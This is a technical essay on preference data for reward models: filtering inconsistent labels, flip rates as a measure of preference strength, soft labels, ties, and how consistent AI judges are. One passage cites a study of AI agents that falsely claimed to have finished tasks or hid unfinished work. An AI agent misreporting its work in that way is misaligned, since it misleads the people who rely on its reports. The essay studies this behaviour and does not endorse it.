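The Skywork-Reward-V2 project gives the strongest evidence that filtering can improve reward models themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained their main models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, human annotators checked a small share of the pairs, using search engines and AI tools when needed. AI judges labeled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found pairs where its predictions differed from the human labels, and collected more pairs like them.

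The second stage was automated. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked labels alone. They kept an existing label if both the gold model and either the best reward model from the first stage or the AI judges agreed with it. They later reversed many of the rejected labels and added those pairs back.

In the second stage, a label counted as "hard" if it contradicted the models. To see whether the models were right, the team asked people to judge samples of the kept and reversed labels. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With an older reward model as the filter, they agreed with only 69% and 57%.

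These rates also limit how many of the pairs were ties. On an exact tie, a person would agree with any label about half the time. Even if people agreed with all the reversed labels on pairs that weren't ties, ties could make up at most 16% of the reversed sample. The same calculation allows up to 28% among the kept labels. Unless the checkers skipped pairs they couldn't decide, the second stage worked as a good filter should, mostly catching wrong labels on items with a clear answer.

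Close comparisons were removed mainly in the first stage, when annotators discarded any pair they couldn't decide between. Many of these pairs seem to have been nearly identical, such as two replies that both asked the user to clarify a vague request and differed only in phrasing. But the team also prioritized objective and uncontroversial items, so trade-offs between defensible answers were less likely to be included.

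In an earlier version of the data, after eight rounds, reward models trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 across the benchmarks. Filtering raised the average to 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs, which a simple filter would have discarded, raised it to 83.0.

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 comes near to testing close comparisons. Its questions, such as naming a color of the rainbow, have several equally good answers, and a reward model does well if it scores all of them similarly and above the wrong ones. The main Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, had a higher overall average than all twelve rival models in the team's comparison, but nine of the twelve beat its 81.2 on Ties. A shortage of close comparisons should lower Ties scores, though this result is weak evidence of that effect because most of the nine were much larger, and Skywork's previous model of the same size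 scored only 74.1.

### Test sets with the same gap

Researchers often also remove close comparisons from the test set. *DualEval* (2026) tests its reward models only on pairs with a decisive human winner, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses only the "much better" pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed strong preference signals when they read through several benchmarks, and suggest these signals may be why training on clear preferences raises scores so much.

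Suppose a reward model trained on unfiltered data picks the response people usually prefer on 94% of clear items and 70% of close ones, while a model trained on filtered data does so on 96% and 58%. On a test set with equal numbers of clear and close items, the unfiltered model scores higher, 82% to 77%. If only a tenth of the test items are close, the filtered model scores higher, 92.2% to 91.6%. A developer who looks only at that second score will conclude that the filter helped.

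Accuracy also misses the exaggerated gaps that a consistency filter produces, because exaggerating a gap doesn't change which response scores higher. A developer can detect them by measuring the loss on the test labels, but only if those labels are unfiltered. For example, when the margin between two responses is 0.5, people choose the better one 62% of the time. On unfiltered labels, a model that correctly predicts 62% has an average loss of 0.66, while one that doubles the gap and predicts 73% has a higher loss of 0.69. If a filter keeps only comparisons with two matching answers, the better response wins 73% of the remaining labels. The exaggerating model then has a lower loss than the correct one, 0.58 compared with 0.61.

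In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in commercial use, researchers trained reward models on pairs that all three annotators had judged the same way. The models were right on about 71% to 73% of test pairs with unanimous labels, but only 59% to 61% of randomly chosen pairs with a single label. Scores on the random set barely changed after training, so the researchers recommend measuring progress on the unanimous set. That is reasonable for checking whether a model has learned anything, since single labels on close items are mostly noise. But a developer who tests only on unanimous pairs can't tell whether the model got better or worse on the others.

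Close comparisons may matter a great deal when a reward model is used to train a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the test responses differ from those the language model produces in training. During training, the reward model scores many of the language model's responses to the same prompt, and these will often be closer in quality than the better and worse responses hand-picked for a benchmark.

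### A comparison that would show the damage

To find out what a filter does, a developer should train two reward models on the same number of items, one on a filtered set and the other on a random sample from the same pool. If she instead compares a model trained on the filtered set with one trained on the whole pool, she can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data. She should then score both models on items left out of both training sets, report the results for clear and close items separately, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

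Each test item needs many judgments, because at a margin of 0.5 even a perfect model matches only 62% of single labels, while random guessing matches 50%. With repeated judgments from several annotators, the developer can compare the model's predicted probability that a response is preferred with the share of judgments that favor it. She should keep contradictory judgments in the test set even if she removes them from the training data.

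Filtering by repeats requires two judgments for every item, including the deleted ones. For the same money, the developer could have bought single judgments on twice as many items. Training a third model on those judgments would make the comparison fairer, because she could check whether they work better than the filtered ones.

No published study appears to have done all this with flips by human annotators. *RA-DPO* (2026) has the closest design, but its task is detecting sexism in texts, and "hard" means that six annotators disagreed. The researchers compared filtered training sets with random ones of the same size and scored easy and hard test cases separately. With 554 training pairs, selecting the most reliable ones did worse than selecting at random. The researchers then selected the most reliable pairs within each level of agreement, so that disputed texts kept their original share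 of the data. This did as well as random selection, so the harm had come from changing the mix of disputed and undisputed texts.

Some evidence also comes from training reward models without removing the disputed pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did this, using agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. Their model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained in the ordinary way, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model's final score. It also improved on the Ties category. The hard pairs were again those on which people disagreed with each other, so the gain might not carry over to pairs on which one person wavers.

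## Using flip rates to measure preference strength

A developer who keeps contradictory judgments can use them to estimate how strong a preference is. If an annotator chooses response A seven of the ten times she sees the same pair, she probably prefers A, but not by much. The noise model converts that count into an estimate of her margin, which is how strongly she prefers A, and a reward model can train directly on the 70% share. The method suits AI judges because asking a machine the same question repeatedly costs little. But the margin is measured in units of choice noise, so anything that changes the noise also changes the estimate.

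### From a count to a margin

In the noise model, an annotator's margin m determines her probability p of choosing A. Solving the formula for m gives

m = ln(p/(1 - p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. Seven choices in ten give a margin of 0.85. Lapses pull the share toward one half and hide part of the preference. If the annotator guesses on 10% of showings, the lapse formula becomes 0.7 = 0.9p + 0.05, so she chooses A 72% of the time when she is paying attention, and her margin rises to 0.96.

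This correction is small compared with the sampling error. Seven choices in ten are compatible with a true share from 40% to 89%, or a margin from -0.4 to 2.1, so the annotator may slightly prefer B.

If an annotator chooses A all ten times, the formula gives an infinite margin. But an annotator with a margin of 3 gives ten identical answers 62% of the time, and one with a margin of 5 does so 94% of the time, so ten showings are hardly enough to distinguish them. Correcting for lapses makes the problem worse, because the estimated probability of choosing A becomes 106%.

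The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves extreme estimates toward what is typical of the dataset. The developer adds a small number of imaginary answers, a, to each side before computing the share. She can work out a from the flip rate f of the whole pool of repeated items:

a = f/(1 - 2f)

The formula assumes that the choice probabilities of different items follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that neither response is favored in advance. If nobody in the pool ever flips, a is zero and the developer doesn't change the counts. If the flip rate is close to 50%, a becomes very large and every estimate moves close to a tie. With a flip rate of 20%, a is 1/3, so she adds a third of an answer to each side.

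| Choices of A | Raw share | Raw margin | Share after shrinkage | Margin after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | Infinite | 80% | 1.4 |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | Infinite | 88% | 1.9 |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 69% | 0.79 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | Infinite | 97% | 3.4 |

Showing a comparison twice gives a very coarse measure of preference strength, because the two answers can only match or differ. Matching answers are only 1.8 times as likely from an annotator with a margin of 3 as from one with no preference. Contradictory answers are more informative, since they are 5.5 times as likely from the annotator with no preference, but they still don't prove a tie.

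### Pooling annotators and items

Few people will judge the same long responses ten times, so a team usually has to combine short records from several annotators. Suppose ten annotators each see an item twice and four of them flip. The noise model gives a typical margin for a flip rate of 40%:

m = ln((1 + √(1 - 2f))/(1 - √(1 - 2f)))

The result, 0.96, measures the size of the margin but not its direction, so it is the same whether or not the ten annotators lean the same way. The share of all 20 answers that favor A doesn't measure the margin's size, because weak preferences and firm disagreement between annotators can produce the same share.

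An average flip rate can still be misleading. If half the annotators have no preference and the other half always make the same choice, the average flip rate is 25% and the formula gives a margin of 1.8, which is wrong for both groups.

A developer can also pool across items by sorting them into groups, such as requests for poems or questions about tax, and using each group's flip rate in the shrinkage formula. The estimate for an item shown only twice then comes mostly from similar items.

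Pooling single answers from very few annotators works badly if the developer wants to name a winner for every item. In the MultiPref dataset, two of the four annotators per item are screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that these two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of items, so the experts' "majority" depends on the tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset. A developer can avoid needing a tie-breaking rule by recording the split as a soft label.

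### Training on a soft label

Let s be the soft label for A and q the probability that the reward model gives to A. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is

loss = -(s × ln q + (1 - s) × ln(1 - q))

Training widens A's score lead while q, the model's predicted probability that A is preferred, is below the soft label s, and narrows it while q is above s. The lead stops changing when the two are equal, which for a soft label of 0.7 happens at a score gap of 0.85. With an ordinary label of 1, training keeps widening the gap because q never reaches 1.

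Ten separate judgments, seven for A and three for B, have exactly the same effect on training as one soft label of 0.7 for A with ten times the weight. So a developer who keeps every repeated answer is already training on soft labels, even if she never calculates them.

This equivalence also helps her decide when to shrink. Two matching answers on a single item suggest too strong a preference. But across many similar items, contradictory pairs balance the matching ones, and a reward model trained on all of them will learn the right share. If she shrinks every label first, the model will learn gaps that are too small. Shrinkage is useful when she needs to use an item's estimate on its own, such as when she sorts items by closeness, or when the model is large enough to memorize each item separately.

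A margin loss uses preference strength differently. It requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount k, which the developer makes larger for stronger preferences:

loss = -ln(1/(1 + exp(-(g - k))))

Here g is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Including k can help a model separate good responses from bad ones, but its scores no longer translate into probabilities. If k is 1 for all ten judgments in the example, training settles at a gap of 1.43 in favor of A, which implies that the annotator chooses A 81% of the time, though she chose it only 70% of the time.

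The developer can also give close pairs less weight. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, trained a model to score Chinese paintings, using the model's own comparisons as training data. They gave a pair full weight when the estimated scores were far apart, and less as the gap approached zero. The weighting raised the rank correlation with expert scores from 0.660 to 0.709. Their training labels recorded only which painting had the higher score, so a near-tie got the same label as a clear win. The experiment shows that such labels do harm on close pairs, but it doesn't compare weighting with soft labels, which would have recorded that the two paintings were nearly equal.

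### Tie buttons

Annotators can report a close comparison themselves if they have a tie button. The statistician Roger Davidson (not Donald Davidson, who studied choices between wagers) extended the Bradley-Terry formula in 1970 to predict how often they will use it:

P(tie) = ν/(exp(g/2) + exp(-g/2) + ν)

Here g is the score gap and ν (nu) is the general tendency to declare ties. When ν is 1, people declare a tie 33% of the time at a gap of 0, 24% at a gap of 2 and 12% at a gap of 4.

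Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots, fit this pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% over all pairs and 21.1% over the most evenly matched ones, and a pair's tie rate correlated with its margin at -0.575. These figures support a link between ties and close comparisons only indirectly, because each margin covers many prompts and two evenly matched chatbots could each win clearly on half of them.

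Discarding ties makes preferences look stronger. Suppose six of ten annotators vote for A, two vote for B and two call it a tie. Without the ties, A's share is 75% and the log-odds margin is 1.10. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A's share is 70% and the margin is 0.85.

Some annotators declare ties much more often than others. Zhao and colleagues also had 15 experts compare paintings, and the experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus ranking. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. If so, the experts who often declared ties either missed differences that their colleagues could see or weren't looking for them.

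Honest ties could produce the same pattern. An expert who declares a tie whenever she is nearly indifferent leaves out the slight preferences that forced choices would have recorded. Over hundreds of pairs, those preferences help to order similar paintings, so her ranking will be rougher than a colleague's even if she looked just as carefully. The appendix gives no coefficient for the relation, and with 15 experts in three separate panels, a few people could account for it.

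A manager can check which pairs an annotator marks as ties. If they are mostly pairs her colleagues disagree on, she is reporting close comparisons. If ties are just as common on pairs her colleagues agree on, she is missing a difference they see or avoiding the work. Davidson's formula can allow for honest differences in how readily annotators declare ties if each annotator has her own tie parameter, ν.

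### Asking for the strength of a preference

An annotator can report how strongly she prefers a response with one extra click, whereas measuring preference strength by repetition takes many more judgments. But people use rating scales differently, and their ratings are noisy too. Broukhim and colleagues collected slider ratings, and for written responses a single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 means that the ratings reflect only differences between the responses. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised the reliability to 0.74.

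If people tend to favor whichever response comes second, a statistical model can subtract the average effect from a numerical rating, but it can't correct an individual choice in the same way. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend continuous ratings for spoken responses, which people have to hear one after the other.

Repeated comparisons can also be used to convert the labels on a rating scale into margins on a common scale. In the study that repeated chatbot comparisons after three days, the flip rates imply a typical margin of about 1.7 for "much better" and about 0.9 for "slightly better". Both figures are based on too few judgments to do more than illustrate the method. A team could use a few hundred planted repeats to estimate a margin for each point on its scale, then collect just one rating for each remaining comparison.

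### Repeating an AI judge's verdict

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of responses that were deliberately close in quality. Each model judged one pair 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the judgments on a pair went against the majority, a share Yagubyan calls the flip rate.

Few items were close to that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and between a quarter and a third of the items had no minority answers. For each judge, eight of the 29 items (28%) had a minority share above 20%. One item reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

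Yagubyan also asked the judges to score each response separately, 50 times, on a ten-point scale. The average gap between two responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and many unstable items had almost no gap. We would expect this if flips come from close comparisons. But many stable items also had small gaps, so the scores and the repeated choices don't measure quite the same thing.

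A single verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50 about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took three verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable items, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts, and even 50 could not guarantee 95%. Yagubyan recommends more repeats for such items, which makes sense for a benchmark that has to pick a winner. For training, the developer doesn't need to know which response is ahead in a near-tie. A split of 26 to 24 gives her a good soft label of 0.52, whereas a majority vote would discard how close the split was.

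A larger test compares flips with the preference strength a judge reports. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. The judge chose from five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts, which gave a reported strength from 0 to 2. She took the strength from one run and counted changes between other runs.

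| Reported strength | Prompts whose outcome changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

The changes counted here include moves to or from a tie, which explains part of the high rate in the first row. Even so, the judge's rating of its preference predicted fairly well how often its verdict would change. A developer who can't run many repeats may get much of the same information by asking an AI judge for a graded verdict.

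Some newer models are more consistent, although the available tests don't involve preferences. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had been honest about unfinished work. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had falsely claimed to be finished or had only failed to mention the gap, which is a close call. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), five judges looked for the step where an agent went wrong. The most consistent judge gave the same answer three times on 19 of 20 cases, and the least consistent did so on five. GPT-6 models were generally more consistent than GPT-5.5 and the older o3.

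Flip rates are less useful for measuring preference strength when the judge is more consistent. If a judge gives the same verdict every time it repeats a comparison, the developer can't tell from those verdicts whether the preference is slight or overwhelming.

### The same responses at another temperature

Developers can make an AI judge more or less consistent with a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, use a simple formula for its effect:

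P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-a/T))

Here a is the judge's underlying preference for A and T is the temperature. The table keeps a at 1 and changes only T.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing A | Flip rate | Margin estimated from flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 47% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 5 |

The estimated margin grows tenfold even though the responses and the underlying preference stay the same. Flip rates are therefore comparable only when the noise level is the same.

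The formula only roughly fits real judges, so a developer can't correct for temperature just by dividing by T. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the average minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The formula predicts no flips at temperature 0. The remaining flips probably come from the servers, where rounding errors vary with how the company batches requests, and a tiny error can change a near-even choice.

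Judges can change their verdicts between runs even at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at that setting on the same responses. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2%. Sonnet's rate was about forty times as high, but that doesn't mean Haiku's preferences were forty times as strong.

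Flip rates also depend on the judge's instructions. Yorke's judge changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts when it explained its reasoning before the verdict, and on 5.6% when shorter instructions asked for the verdict alone. The shorter instructions also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge became more consistent partly by calling more answers equal.

The same problem arises with people, because some annotators are noisier than others. A team can still compare flip rates between items if the same annotators judged them under the same conditions.

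### Verdicts that depend on the wording

A low temperature can make a judge's weak preference look strong. Suppose a judge slightly favors A under half of all reasonable wordings of its instructions and slightly favors B under the other half. At a temperature of 1, its verdicts vary from call to call under every wording, so the developer can see that the comparison is close. Near zero, its verdict under any given wording is the same on every call, so a developer who uses only one wording will see no flips and assume that the preference is strong.

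Feng and colleagues found that lowering Qwen3.6-27B's temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%. But their measure of how much the verdict depended on the wording rose almost fivefold.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested rewordings on a wider range of tasks, mostly ratings and yes-or-no questions. In one example, judges assessed whether a response was "understandable" under one wording and "clear and easy to comprehend" under another. With fixed wording and a temperature near zero, the five judges' repeated answers had an average kappa of 0.89. Across five wordings, it fell to 0.24 according to the text, or 0.40 according to the average in the results table. Ten human annotators using the same reworded instructions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80.

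The drop with rewording varied from task to task. Judges were steadier when they checked an answer against supplied evidence than when they rated its general quality. Still, the drop suggests that a developer should spread her repeats over several wordings. Fifty calls with one wording measure the judge's preference very precisely, but only for that wording. Splitting them into five calls with each of ten wordings shows whether the preference holds under a change that shouldn't matter.

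### Stable answers for the wrong reason

If a judge always picks the first response, its repeated verdicts will suggest an overwhelming preference when the order is fixed and a perfect tie when the order is random. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports milder position bias in two widely used judges. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, but its share of verdicts for the first position was 19 percentage points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points from an even split.

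Averaging over both orders removes position bias from the soft label, but it can make a pair look like a tie when the judge is choosing by position. The developer can check for this as she would with annotators, by swapping the order on only some of the repeats. Yagubyan shuffled the order across the 50 trials, so some of the instability in that study may also come from position.

Swapping the order won't expose a judge that consistently uses the wrong criterion. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine human annotators. Disagreement among the humans can't explain this, because the average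 correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. LLaMA also scored responses 23 points too high on average.

An annotator who always chooses the longer response also has a very large margin, but it reflects only how consistently she applies her rule. Incomparable responses cause the opposite problem, since an even split between them doesn't mean they have equal value.

A developer has to check an AI judge's margins against human choices before using them in place of people's margins. In *ReFigBench* (2026), an AI judge scored attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its preferred version matched the human choice 46.7% of the time when its scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% when they were more than ten apart. Two humans who judged the same pair agreed only 59.1% of the time. The size of the judge's gap was therefore informative about human preferences, but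 it was a poor guide to when people would declare a tie. Counting gaps of up to two points as ties raised agreement across wins, losses and ties only from 51.2% to 52.6%.

Broukhim and colleagues found a similar relation for chatbot responses. When an AI model gave two responses very different scores, one person's rating picked the panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time. When the scores were closest, it did so 49% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. They suggest collecting two human ratings per written pair if the AI scores differ by more than 23 points, and three otherwise. A developer who doesn't trust AI margins as soft labels can still use them to decide which pairs need more human ratings.
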